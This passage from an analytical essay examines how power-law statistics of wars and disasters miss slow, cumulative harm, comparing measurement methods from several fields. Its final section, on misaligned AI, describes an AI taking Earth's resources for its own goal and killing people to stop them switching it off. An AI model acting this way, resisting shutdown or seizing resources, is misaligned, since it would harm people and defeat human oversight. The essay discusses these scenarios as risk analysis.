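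| Observation window | Decline of 2 per cent a year | Three Kingdoms wars | Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 years | 18 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 25 years | 40 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| 50 years | 64 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 100 years | 87 | 19 | 3.2 |

The Second World War reaches its full toll of about 3 per cent after six years, so a longer window adds nothing. The Three Kingdoms wars have almost the same toll over ten years but six times the toll over a century. The steady decline has a higher toll than either at every window, and its toll is still rising at 100 years.

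A forecaster can test for this by measuring the largest loss that a process causes in any window of a given length, then lengthening the window. The loss from an event stops growing once the window is as long as the event, while the loss from gradual harm keeps growing. The percentage lost can mislead at long windows because it cannot exceed 100. The decline in the table takes 87 per cent in a century and 98 per cent in two, which looks like levelling off although the process has not slowed. The logarithm of the surviving share avoids this problem because it falls by the same amount every year for as long as the decline continues.

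Deaths from separate wars also add up as the window grows, but they are concentrated in a few years. A window from 1914 to 1945 contains about 88 million deaths, nearly all of them from the ten or so years of the two world wars. No ten years of the steady decline account for nearly all of its loss. A forecaster therefore has to look at how the loss accumulates as well as at the final total.

A population decline of 2 per cent a year is roughly four times as fast as the losses of the Second World War, which killed an average of about 0.5 per cent of humanity per year. It would shrink the population by 18 per cent in its first decade, far above Steinhardt's 1 per cent threshold. His dataset rule would still exclude it, because the decline lasts more than ten years. Cirillo and Taleb's 25-year cut would split it into four enormous events per century, but only if it were an armed conflict. EM-DAT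 might record parts of it if governments declared emergencies, and the number of entries would then depend on how often they did so.

As with habitat loss, the decline could come entirely from fewer births. A population shrinking by 2 per cent a year falls to about 55 per cent of its original size in a generation of 30 years. If keeping numbers steady takes about 2.1 children per woman, a lasting average of about 1.15 would eventually produce this rate of decline, even if everyone lived to a normal age. South Korea's average has been below 1.15 in recent years. The test therefore has to use population size rather than a death toll.

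Limiting the period over which losses are counted, instead of how long the event can last, would help capture fast declines but not slower ones. Suppose a catastrophe means any loss of at least 10 per cent within ten years, no matter how long the whole process lasts. A population that loses just under 10 per cent per decade never meets this definition, yet about 65 per cent of it is gone after a century. A shorter period with the same threshold misses faster declines too, which matters for forecasting questions that require the deaths to occur within five years.

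Extinctions are an extreme case. The prehistoric wave of extinctions among large mammals removed about 34 per cent of all mammal species in 40,000 years, when Steinhardt would have expected about 4 per cent at the background rate. The loss averages about 0.01 per cent of species per decade, too little for any ten-year rule to count. Steinhardt himself switched from counting events to comparing rates when he studied extinctions. He also points out the opposite problem, that a very long window hides a sudden event among quiet years. Measured over million-year periods, bursts of extinction are only 2 to 10 times the background rate, but the rate in the single year of an asteroid strike would be far higher. A forecaster therefore needs to compare windows of several lengths.

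The test works best in hindsight. In 1941 the toll of the Second World War was still growing with every month added to the window, and nobody could have known from the figures alone that the growth would stop in 1945. The Atlantic slave trade would have looked like gradual harm at any time in its first two centuries, though it too ended. While a harm is under way, a forecaster can measure only past windows and has to judge from the harm's causes whether it is likely to stop.

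## The argument that event statistics miss gradual harm, premise by premise

The argument against event-based statistics is that gradual harm fits badly into them under any rules, even if compilers changed the ones that keep slow harm off their lists. The argument has five premises, and the third and fourth are meant to follow from those before them.

1. A forecaster can fit a tail only to many completed, separable and comparable events.
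2. Gradual side-effect harm produces a trajectory, the path over time of a quantity such as population. Often there is only one, and it has not ended.
3. Such harm is therefore missing from the sample.
4. The fitted tail therefore sets no limit on how likely or how large such harm could be.
5. The harm from a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers never intended, may be of this kind.

The fifth premise needs evidence about AI. The other four are about statistics, and they stand or fall regardless of how dangerous AI is.

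### What a tail fit requires

Interstate wars come close to meeting the conditions in the first premise. In Clauset's data, 79 per cent of wars ended within two years of starting, so a compiler could record a final death toll. There are also enough wars to estimate the exponent, although what counts as "many" events is a matter of degree. The standard error is about 14 per cent of the exponent for Clauset's 51 large wars, 24 per cent for Steinhardt's 17 strict catastrophes and 100 per cent for a single event, which is too few.

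The events also need to be of the same kind. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares the tolls of whole wars with the tolls of separate clashes within one war. The density exponents are about 1.5 to 1.7 for wars and 2.5 for clashes, which correspond to exceedance exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 and 1.5. A war above a given size therefore has roughly a 25 per cent chance of also exceeding ten times that size, while a clash has roughly a 3 per cent chance. The two findings are consistent, since simulated wars made up of such clashes have totals with about the same exponent as real wars. A forecaster who changes the unit of counting, for example from clashes to wars, needs to fit a new exponent.

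A standard fit also assumes that events are independent and that the process behind them stays constant. Real conflicts meet these conditions only loosely. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) reports that, over about 200 years, the intervals between conflicts for pairs of states follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, so conflicts come in clusters with long gaps between them. This is compatible with the constant rate that Clauset found for wars worldwide, because many irregular sequences mixed together tend to look like random arrivals. The first premise is sound as long as it requires only approximate independence.

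### Four ways in which gradual harm goes missing

Gradual harm can drop out of a sample for several reasons, which need different remedies. The simplest is a rule that excludes it, such as a ten-year limit on how long an event may last. A compiler can fix this by dropping the rule, at least for slow harms that have ended. The Atlantic slave trade, for example, has a beginning, an end and an estimated toll, so it could be a single entry in a dataset. While the rule remains, robustness tests provide little reassurance. When Cirillo and Taleb deleted conflicts at random, the shape parameter fell below 1 only if most of the deleted conflicts were among the largest. But a rule against long harms removes entries systematically, and some of them may be among the largest.

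A harm may also be unfinished when the compiler counts it. The last entry on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the war against Islamic State, was still going on in 2015, so its recorded toll was only a minimum. Statisticians call a figure right-censored when they know only that the true value is larger. Einmahl, Fils-Villetard and Guillou (2008), in *Statistics of extremes under random censoring*, illustrate the problem with 2,754 men diagnosed with AIDS in Australia before July 1991. By the end of the study, 1,708 of them had died. The researchers knew only that the other 1,046 had survived at least until doctors stopped following them. Treating those survival times as complete would make long survival look rarer than it was.

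To correct for unfinished observations, one estimates the tail's shape parameter as usual and then divides it by the share of the largest observations that are complete. For the AIDS patients, the correction made a difference of about ten years to the survival time that one man in a thousand was estimated to exceed. The exceedance exponent is the reciprocal of the shape parameter, so the correction multiplies the exponent by the same share. One unfinished conflict among Cirillo and Taleb's 331 makes no visible difference. If a tenth of them were unfinished, the exponent would fall from 0.67 to 0.60, and the chance that a conflict above some size is also above a thousand times that size would rise from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

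This correction works only if the point at which counting stops is unrelated to the eventual toll, which is doubtful for gradual harm. When a compiler stops counting, a slow harm may have a small toll, even if it will continue for centuries and end up larger than any war. *Tail empirical process and weighted extreme value index estimator* (2018) describes research on this kind of dependence as a new topic. Minkah and de Wet (2017), in *A Simulation Comparison of Estimators of Conditional Extreme Value Index*, found that the performance of such estimates also depends partly on the share of unfinished cases. Einmahl and colleagues consider estimation impossible if the largest observations are all unfinished. A single continuing decline supplies no complete observations, so the correction would divide by zero and the forecaster would know only a minimum toll.

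A shared driver causes a different failure by breaking the assumptions of independence and constancy. Cirillo and Taleb defend independence by asking how a rebellion in China in 755 could depend on the Arab siege of Constantinople in 717. Such links are normal in gradual displacement. Demand for farmland can drive forest clearing in many countries at once, and each clearing makes the next more harmful because fewer refuges remain. Suppose a forecaster records the losses in 50 forests, and the logarithms of any two losses have a correlation of 0.2. The forecaster estimates the exponent from the average of those logarithms, which is as uncertain as an average from fewer than five independent losses.

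A driver that grows over time also makes past rates misleading. If the rate of loss doubles every 20 years, the average over a century is less than a third of the rate at its end. Wars seem to be an exception. Clauset calls it a "profound mystery" that their number and sizes look stable when populations, states and weapons have changed so much. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect land clearing to stay stable. A statistician can build the driver into the model, but must then measure how the driver changes over time, and the list of events adds little to that measurement.

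Event statistics miss some harm because nobody attributes it to its cause. Cirillo and Taleb note that the toll of the siege of Jerusalem includes deaths from famine, while the tolls of some other wars include only direct military victims. If every toll were too low by the same proportion, the exponent would not change, but events above a given size would look rarer than they are. With an exponent of 0.6, halving all the tolls would make such events look about a third rarer.

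Gradual harm can be missing from the record entirely, and correcting the tail of the distribution can't recover harm that nobody recorded. Historians rarely overlook a very bloody war, but a death from hunger ten years after a family lost its land looks like any other death from hunger, and a birth that never happens leaves nothing to attribute to a cause.

### Cutting the record into blocks

The most direct objection to the second premise is that a forecaster can divide any record into blocks of time. A century of decline then becomes ten decades, each with a start, an end and a countable loss. The method is sound when the harms are short compared with the blocks, which is why hydrologists can study the largest flood of each year.

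For gradual harm, however, the toll depends on the length of the block. A steady decline of 2 per cent a year produces a far larger toll in a century-long block than in a decade-long one, just as it does with a longer observation window. Clauset recounts that Richardson found a similar problem with the British coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

Fitting a curve to the blocks does not help. The loss in each decade of that decline is 18.3 per cent. With a threshold of 18 per cent, the averaging formula gives an exceedance exponent of about 60, which makes a decade with twice the loss practically impossible. This is correct, but the losses accumulate, and the size of the worst decade gives no information about how many more decades of loss will follow.

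Blocks can even produce a convincing heavy tail from a smooth trend. Geologists divide the past 544 million years into 77 stages, and palaeontologists count how many families of marine animals died out in each. The counts are compatible with a power law that has a density exponent of 2. Some researchers took this as a sign that ecosystems drift towards a critical state, in which a small disturbance can set off extinctions of any size. Newman and Eble, in *Decline in extinction rates and scale invariance in the fossil record*, offered a simpler explanation. The average extinction rate has fallen over time, and they found that it closely follows

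x = B/(t − t₀)

where x is the number of families lost per million years, t is the time, and B and t₀ are constants. The length of time that the rate spends near a value x is proportional to B/x², the size of the slope dt/dx. The chance of finding a rate of x in a randomly chosen stage therefore falls as x to the power of minus 2. This is the observed power law, and the derivation contains no separate extinction events at all.

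Newman and Eble acknowledge that they ignore the bursts of mass extinction and the unequal lengths of the stages. With their constants, the smooth rate falls only from about 12 families per million years to about 4, too narrow a range to explain the largest extinctions. The stages range from about 1 million to 20 million years, according to Newman and Palmer in *Models of Extinction*, so the choice of blocks can affect the tolls more than the decline does. In their example, one researcher divided each stage's losses by its length, which made the late Triassic extinction look 20 times as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. It actually killed about half as many families, but in an unusually short stage.

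Time bins of equal length remove this distortion. *Thresholds of temperature change for mass extinctions* uses bins of about 10 million years and finds no correlation between a bin's length and its extinction rate. The extinction tolls can then be compared, though each still depends on the bin length the researcher chose.

### Droughts and other pulses

Slow harm is also rarely steady. People may clear a forest over decades, but many of the animals die in droughts, fires and hard winters, which have dates and death tolls. A list of events might therefore record gradual harm as a series of separate events.

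Such pulses are real, but their tolls do not show whether the population recovers between them. Suppose a drought kills 20 per cent of each of two herds every ten years. The first herd lives in open country and regrows completely before the next drought. The second has lost much of its land to farms and makes up only half of each loss, so it ends each decade 10 per cent smaller. After ten droughts and the regrowth that follows them, about 35 per cent of the second herd remains. Yet every drought kills the same share of both herds, so a record of those shares would be identical for the two. If the record counts deaths instead, the droughts even seem to get milder for the shrinking herd, from 20 deaths per hundred original animals in the first to fewer than 8 in the tenth.

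The fossil record contains both pulses and long crises. According to *Timing and periodicity of Phanerozoic marine biodiversity and environmental change*, the Late Ordovician mass extinction came in two pulses between about 446 and 443 million years ago. The Late Devonian crisis lasted from about 372 to 359 million years ago and was driven by an unusually low rate at which new species formed, the equivalent of a low birth rate in a population. Palaeontologists still count it as one of the "Big Five" mass extinctions, alongside others that were over in a geological instant. It is easy to list a slow process in a table of events, but listing it does not make its toll comparable with the others.

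Palaeontologists cannot always tell from fossils alone whether an extinction was gradual. Newman and Palmer explain that the last known fossil of a rare group usually dates from before the group died out, so a sudden extinction can appear to spread over several geological stages.

### Extinctions as countable events

Extinction is a discrete event, since each species dies out once, at a particular time. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* estimates that about 543 vertebrate species have been lost since 1900. At the background rate, only 9 of the 29,400 species in the study would die out in 150 years. *Forty years later*, a review of the Big Five mass extinctions, describes two analyses of extinction sizes that found no statistical break between mass extinctions and ordinary ones, so a single process could account for both. Forecasters make much the same assumption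 when they extrapolate from small wars to very large ones.

This objection is partly right, because displacement does supply statistics when a researcher pools many victims. But the sizes in these studies measure how many families or genera vanish in the same geological stage, not how much of one species dies. A single species is a sample of one, and it can go extinct only once, after any forecast of its extinction has been made.

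A forecaster could use the average extinction rate for other species, which is 1.8 per cent since 1900 (543 of 29,400 species). However, this average combines species whose habitat people have destroyed with species whose habitat is intact, and the hard part is usually deciding which group a given species belongs to. The fossil record provides little evidence about causes. Newman and Palmer report that mass extinctions account for only about 35 per cent of the extinction of families, and that researchers have no firm evidence favouring any one cause for the other 65 per cent. They also warn that an exponential curve fits the sizes of extinctions about as well as a power law, which leaves the chance of the very largest extinctions uncertain.

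### What humanity's survival shows

Humanity's history is better evidence against slow collapse than any list of events. People have existed for at least 200,000 years, and their numbers have grown enormously. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this survival to estimate an upper limit on the hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction each year, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is r per year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is e^(−200,000r). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, that chance is less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 it is 10 per cent, so the true rate is probably below that too. The paper also uses the longer survival of the genus *Homo*, which gives a likely limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

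The calculation does not depend on how people would have died out, so it covers slow natural causes as well as sudden ones. Population growth is even stronger evidence, because a slow collapse would reduce the population long before extinction. World population has risen from about 200 million in the year 220 to more than 8 billion, an average of 0.2 per cent a year. A worldwide decline of 2 per cent a year cannot have lasted long during that time.

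This evidence is much weaker when the cause is new. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits apply only to natural causes, and 200,000 years of survival before a cause existed give no information about its effects. If people had lived with a new cause for 50 years, the method that gives 1 in 87,000 would rule out only hazard rates above about 4.6 per cent a year. Even that limit is too reassuring for gradual harm. A species with an extinction debt counts as surviving until its last individual dies, and its hazard is close to zero at first and rises as the population shrinks.

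World totals also don't show what happened to particular peoples. The human population grew during the centuries in which European settlers took land from Indigenous peoples in the Americas and Australia, many of whom suffered catastrophic losses. Human population growth also helped displace other species. A forest bird's population could have grown for just as long before the first farmers arrived.

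### What the tail implies about other kinds of harm

These objections don't refute the fourth premise. A tail fitted to events estimates only the risk from events. If the fit is right, the total risk of losing a given share of humanity is at least that high, because slow harm can only add to it. Forecasters therefore have a reason not to treat the estimate as an upper bound. But the added risk could be very small, and the premise gives no reason to think that slow harm is likely.

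A dispute about AI illustrates the problem. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, MichaelDickens (2024) called AI the most important source of existential risk. In the comments, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at roughly 30 per cent, and the chance of superintelligent AI within ten years at perhaps 20 per cent. Another commenter multiplied these to get a 6 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, and checked the result against power laws for wars. With an exponent of 1.60, a loss has a 2.51 per cent chance of growing tenfold, so a 6 per cent chance of extinction would imply a 239 per cent chance of losing at least 10 per cent of humanity. Since this is impossible, the commenter suggested that the extinction estimate was far too high.

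The calculation treats 1.60 as an exceedance exponent, but it is the average of published density exponents for battle deaths per war, which range from 1.35 to 1.74. Clauset's 1.53 is also a density exponent. The exceedance exponent that matches 1.60 is 0.60. With 0.60, a loss has a 25 per cent chance of becoming ten times as large, and the implied chance of losing at least 10 per cent of humanity is 24 per cent. This is high but possible, so it does not produce the supposed contradiction.

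The commenter also pointed out that the true curve must bend downwards before it reaches the whole population. That bend would raise the implied chance of a 10 per cent loss above 24 per cent. The contradiction would return if fewer than 6 per cent of such losses went on to kill everyone, but the record of past wars cannot show whether this is so.

MichaelDickens rejected the curve for a different reason. He thought superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or no one, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed about 10 per cent of people at around 1 in 1,000. On his figures, about 98 per cent of the AI catastrophes that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, compared with 25 per cent under the power law. He added that power laws often suit mixtures of many different kinds of event, and that he saw little reason to expect a power law here. This applies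 the fourth premise's reasoning to a fast harm. It is a good reason not to judge his 6 per cent estimate by war statistics, but it does not support that estimate, which rests on his own rough judgement about AI.

The exchange concerned losses within ten years, but an all-or-nothing outcome can also happen slowly. A population that shrinks by 2 per cent a year loses 10 per cent of its original size by the sixth year and 90 per cent after 114 years. If nothing can stop the decline, a 10 per cent loss almost always grows to 90 per cent eventually, so the larger loss is nearly as likely as the smaller one.

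## How other fields put numbers on slow harm

Epidemiologists, hydrologists, conservation biologists and economists each have working methods for measuring losses that build up over years. These methods start with a continuous record, such as weekly deaths or monthly rainfall, rather than a list of disasters. Researchers then compare the record with a baseline, the level they treat as normal. The choice of baseline largely determines how much of a slow loss they detect.

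### Excess deaths and moving baselines

Researchers use excess deaths to count the victims of heat waves, and can use them to measure other harms too. If statisticians expect 1,000 deaths in a city in a month and the city registers 1,150, the excess is 150, or 15 per cent. Statistical offices often use the average of the previous five years as the expected number.

A five-year average works well as a baseline for a sudden harm, because the years before it were normal. A slow harm has already raised the number of deaths in those years, so it becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the death rate rises by 1 per cent every year. The average of the previous five years is then about 97 per cent of the current rate, so the office reports an excess of 3 per cent every year, even though the death rate rises by 64 per cent over 50 years. The table shows the fiftieth year for a constant population of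 10 million that started with 10 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

| Baseline | Excess in year 50 | Excess deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the previous five years | 3 per cent | 4,800 |
| Trend of the previous five years, extended by one year | less than 0.1 per cent | fewer than 100 |
| Death rate in the starting year | 64 per cent | 64,000 |

Some statisticians extend the recent trend instead of averaging, so that gradual changes such as ageing are not mistaken for a new harm. In this example, extending the trend also removes almost all of the harm from the estimate.

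The starting-year baseline shows the rise, but that rise includes the effects of everything else that changed in half a century. An older population has a higher death rate even if nobody's health has got worse, so researchers have to compare people of the same age. Even then, the baseline misses a harm that cancels an improvement. Suppose better medicine would have cut the death rate by 1 per cent a year, but a new harm holds it level. After 50 years the rate is 65 per cent higher than it would have been, yet all three baselines show no excess. To detect this harm, researchers have to forecast what would have happened without it, and such forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they run.

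Counting deaths has another weakness over long periods, because everyone dies exactly once. A population with 100,000 births a year and a life expectancy of 80 settles at 8 million people. If something shortens lives to 76 years, deaths exceed 100,000 a year for some decades and then return to 100,000, because in the long run deaths cannot exceed births. By then the population is 400,000 smaller, so the death rate per head stays about 5 per cent higher. A rate is therefore a safer measure of slow harm than a count, although neither accounts for births that never happen.

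### Attributable fractions

Air pollution kills at much the same rate from one year to the next, so it produces little or no excess over recent years. Epidemiologists measure it by comparing people who breathe cleaner and dirtier air. They follow both groups for years, adjust for differences such as smoking, and estimate the relative risk, RR, which is the death rate in dirtier air divided by the death rate in cleaner air. The share of deaths in the dirtier air that they attribute to the difference is

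(RR − 1)/RR

Suppose that every extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre raises the death rate by 8 per cent. A city's air contains 15 micrograms, and the researcher takes 5 as the baseline. The attributable fraction is 0.08/1.08, or 7.4 per cent. If the city has 100,000 deaths a year, pollution above that level accounts for 7,400 of them, and the annual estimate stays the same as long as the pollution level does. With a baseline of zero, the estimate would be 10,900.

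The World Health Organization attributes about 6.7 million premature deaths in 2019 to outdoor and household air pollution combined. At that rate, air pollution takes about eleven years to cause the 73 million deaths that Cirillo and Taleb list for the Second World War. Yet lists of catastrophes include the war and omit air pollution. Comparing deaths alone does understate the war's relative harm, because the war killed many more young people, who lost more years of life.

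This method works only if somebody already suspects the cause and has measured people's exposure to it. The fractions for different causes also overlap. A smoker in a polluted city who dies of lung cancer can count towards both smoking and pollution, so the fractions for all causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. For a worldwide harm, the most serious limit is that the method needs a comparison group. If a harm reached everyone equally, researchers would have no less exposed people to compare with and would have to go back to comparing the present with the past.

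### Droughts as spells below a threshold

Hydrologists work from continuous records of rain or river flow and must decide which shortages to count as droughts. In the 1960s, Vujica Yevjevich proposed a rule that hydrologists call the theory of runs. The researcher sets a threshold, marks each unbroken run of values below it, and records the run's length and total shortfall. *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Extreme Hydrological Events* uses the same scheme, defining duration as the end time minus the start time and deficit as the sum of the gaps between the index and the threshold.

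Suppose a river normally carries 100 units of water a year and the drought threshold is 80. Yearly flows of 90, 70, 60, 75 and 85 contain one drought, which lasts three years and has a deficit of 10 + 20 + 5 = 35. A single year with a flow of 45 would have the same deficit but a duration of one year. Reporting both duration and deficit distinguishes the long drought from the short one, which a single total would not do.

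The usual record for rainfall is the Standardized Precipitation Index. Keyantash (2014), in *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, notes that an international declaration recommended it as the preferred index for meteorological drought. To calculate it, a hydrologist adds up the rain over a chosen number of months, compares the total with totals for the same months in a reference period, and expresses the difference in standard deviations. A value of −1 means the period was drier than about 84 per cent of comparable periods. In the Integrated Drought Management Programme's *Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI)*, a drought requires an unbroken run of negative values that reaches −1, and it lasts until the index returns to zero. Accounts differ on whether the drought starts with the first negative value or only at −1.

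The number of months over which the index adds up rain matters as much as the threshold. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes versions that cover anything from 1 to 48 months. A three-month index crosses zero often and yields many short droughts, while a 48-month index yields fewer, longer ones from the same rain. Hydrologists can use both, because a short drought can ruin a crop and a long one can empty an aquifer. Publishing several versions side by side handles the window problem better than the single cut-off in most catastrophe lists, although even 48 months is short for a harm that takes generations.

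The baseline is a reference period, which the Joint Research Centre sets at 1981 to 2010. The Integrated Drought Management Programme advises using at least 20 years of data and ideally 30. In a drying climate, the index reflects the accumulated decline only if this period is fixed. Suppose yearly rainfall averages 1,000 millimetres with a standard deviation of 200, and the average then falls by 5 millimetres a year. Against the original period, an average year scores −1 after 40 years and −2 after 80. If the baseline were always the latest 30 years, an average year would stay at about −0.4, however dry the region became.

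Using the fixed period shows the drying, but the method then fails to divide the record into separate events. In a stable climate, half of all years are below normal, and if each year is independent of the last, a run of such years lasts two years on average. If the average settled at −1, 84 per cent of years would be below the old normal and runs would last about six years. At −2, they would last about 44 years. The droughts merge until the record holds hardly any completed ones, and the forecaster again has a single harm with no end date.

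### The Red List's decline and extinction criteria

Conservation biologists needed rules that work before a species disappears. IUCN (2012) sets out the current version for its Red List, in which a species qualifies as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria. Under criterion A, the assessor estimates how much the population shrinks over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, and compares the loss with fixed thresholds. A generation is the average age of the parents of newborn individuals. The window can lie in the past (A2), in the future (A3) or across both (A4), but it can extend at most 100 years into the future. A separate rule, A1, applies to past declines whose causes are understood, reversible and no longer active.

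| Category | Loss required under A2 to A4 | Loss required under A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Endangered | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Critically Endangered | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |

The two columns differ because the Red List treats an unfinished decline as more serious than one whose cause has ended. A species that has lost 60 per cent of its population is Endangered if the cause may still be at work, but only Vulnerable if the cause has stopped for good. Event lists, by contrast, work best with harms that are over.

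IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2022) explain that generations serve as a measure of how fast a population turns over, and that changes over less than ten years are hard to measure. Scaling the window to generation length can greatly affect how a species is classified. A species whose three generations fit into ten years can decline by 2 per cent a year, lose 18 per cent over its ten-year window and stay off the threatened list. At the same rate, humans, with 25-year generations, would lose 78 per cent of their population over a 75-year window and count as Endangered. With 27-year generations, the loss would exceed 80 per cent and humans would count as Critically Endangered.

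Any system with thresholds has that sensitivity, and these thresholds are conventions. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akcakaya, 2026) reports that conservationists widely regard the criteria as the most comprehensive and objective system of their kind. IUCN says that its numbers reflect broad consultation and have no formal justification. The system is still useful for comparing species and following them over time, but the difference between losses of 78 and 81 per cent is not a deep one.

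A backward-looking window can also understate the decline of a population that was growing before it shrank. Suppose world population had started to fall by 2 per cent a year in 2026. By 2061 it would be about 4.1 billion, half its peak. Under criterion A2, assessors would compare that with the 1986 total of just under 5 billion and find a loss of less than a fifth, too little even for Vulnerable. Criterion A3 avoids this by projecting forwards from the peak, so it could apply as soon as there was good reason to expect the decline to continue, but it depends on the projection being right. IUCN accepts inference from known threats such as habitat loss, which lets assessors act early but gives them more room to disagree.

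The IUCN measures population size by counting only mature individuals, so a harm that prevents births does not make the count fall any faster until the missing children would have grown up. For humans that delay is around two decades, and an assessor who relied only on past counts would miss the harm during that time.

Criterion E instead uses a modelled probability of extinction. A species is Critically Endangered if that probability is at least 50 per cent within ten years or three generations, and Endangered if it is at least 20 per cent within 20 years or five generations, with a limit of 100 years in both cases. A population of 8 billion that shrinks by 2 per cent a year takes nearly 800 years to fall to 1,000 people, so the chance that this decline would cause extinction within a century is practically zero. Humanity would then be Endangered under criterion A but far below the threshold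 under criterion E. The results differ because criterion A measures how much of the population has been lost, while criterion E, like a forecast that covers only extinction this century, measures the chance of losing all of it within a set period.

### Peak-to-trough losses in economics

Economists study rare disasters partly to explain why shares have earned so much more than government bills. One explanation is that investors demand a reward for the risk of an economic collapse, and testing it requires knowing how often economies collapse and how badly. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) measured each fall in income per person from its peak to its lowest point and kept those of at least 15 per cent. He found 60 in 35 countries over a century, or 1.7 per cent per country per year. He called the 15 per cent threshold arbitrary and saw no reason to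 measure falls over a fixed period, since nobody knows at the start of a war how long it will last.

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, lowered the threshold to 10 per cent and added data on consumer spending. If income per person falls from 100 to 96, 91 and 87 in successive years, then rises to 92, their method counts a three-year disaster of 13 per cent, although income never falls by much more than 5 per cent in a single year. They found 95 disasters in spending across 24 countries and 152 in output across 36. The average loss was a little over 20 per cent and the average duration about three and a half years.

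The sizes of these disasters follow a curve like those for wars, but with a much thinner tail. *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* (Barro and Ursua, 2011) describes a fit to the ratio of normal to disaster income, which doubles each time the remaining income halves. The exceedance exponent in the upper tail is about 4.2 for spending and 3.5 for output, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for deaths in wars. In this tail, only about 9 per cent of the disasters that cut output to a given fraction of normal go on to cut it to half that fraction. Part of the difference from wars comes from the choice of scale, but the thinner tail may also reflect missing data, because accounts are rarely kept when an economy is almost destroyed. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, have no figures for much of the Second World War.

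The method allows for disasters of any length, as long as they end. Barro and Ursúa divided their 95 spending disasters by the 343 years they lasted in total and concluded that a disaster has about a 28 per cent chance of ending in any given year. They mention in passing that all of them ended. If the 28 per cent applied to every decline, the chance of one lasting more than 50 years would be about 1 in 11 million. The sample contains no decline with a cause that persists, so this figure is not evidence about how long one would last.

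The trough also can't be identified until it has passed. With data up to 2009, Barro and Ursua found that the financial crisis had not yet produced a 10 per cent fall in any country in their samples. Greece was in the output sample, and by 2013 its economy had shrunk by about a quarter. Russia's 48 per cent fall from 1989 to 1998 would also have looked like a much smaller disaster halfway through.

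A loss can also be large without any fall to measure. Barro mentions that the economists Timothy Kehoe and Edward Prescott count slow growth in New Zealand and Switzerland from the 1970s to the 1990s as depressions. If income grows by 0.5 per cent a year for 20 years instead of 2.5 per cent, it ends up 33 per cent below where it would have been, but the peak-to-trough method records no loss because income rose every year. Barro adjusted his disasters for trend growth, which turns a fall of 35 per cent over five years into one of 43 per cent, but he did so only for falls that had already passed the threshold.

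Averages also hide losses. If everyone starts with the same income, and a tenth of the population loses half of it while the rest gain 10 per cent, income per person rises by 4 per cent. Barro and Ursúa acknowledge that their measure ignores distribution. That is reasonable for a study of national wealth and asset prices, but the measure would be a bad choice for a harm in which one group takes over another's resources.

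The recovery after the trough also matters. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, estimates that the average disaster takes six years to reach its trough and that countries regain about half of the lost spending afterwards. *Recovery from economic disasters* estimates that the average loss of output stays above 20 per cent for as long as 20 years and takes more than 50 to disappear. Peak-to-trough statistics give a fall of 25 per cent the same score however long the recovery takes, although a steady recovery over four years costs half a year's income and one over 50 years costs more than six years' income. A summed deficit, as in drought statistics, would capture this difference.

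### Baseline and time scale

Every one of these methods needs a baseline and a time scale, and good practice is to state both beside the result.

| Method | Baseline | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths | Expected deaths, often the average of the previous five years | A week to a year |
| Attributable fraction | A lower level of exposure | Usually a year of deaths |
| Drought spells | A reference period, such as 1981 to 2010 | Rain added up over 1 to 48 months, plus the length of each spell |
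| Red List criterion A | The population at the start of the window | Ten years or three generations |
| Peak to trough | The last peak | The time the fall took |

Stating these choices lets another researcher change one and see how much the answer moves, as with the death rate that is 3 per cent or 64 per cent too high in the same year, depending on the baseline. It does not settle which baseline is right. Measuring a slow harm requires a baseline from before the harm began, or a forecast of what would have happened without it, and either way the researcher has to know roughly what the harm is. The size of a drought spell or a peak-to-trough loss is also not final until it ends, whereas death rates and criterion A can be applied while a decline is still going on.

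## Whether harm from a misaligned AI would be gradual

The fifth premise of the argument is that a misaligned AI may harm people much as farming harms forest birds. This premise needs an account of how an AI would do the harm, and writers on AI have proposed several that are easy to confuse. An AI might take land, energy and materials for a goal of its own, indifferent to the people who depend on them. Companies and governments might replace people with AI until people have no influence left, even if no AI seeks power. Or many small harms might weaken society until a shock brings it down. Only the first account works in the same way as habitat loss, and the harm it describes might happen too fast to be gradual.

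### Taking resources without hostility

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two thought experiments about AIs that are indifferent to people. In one, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the other, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the task. Both rest on the orthogonality thesis, that a system with any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that most final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying switched on.

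An AI that builds computers on farmland is like the farmer who clears a forest. It wants the land, and the people who go hungry are a side effect. But the paperclip AI might also kill people to stop them from switching it off, as a farmer shoots wolves to protect his sheep. Their deaths would then be a means to its goal, and it would have a reason to finish quickly.

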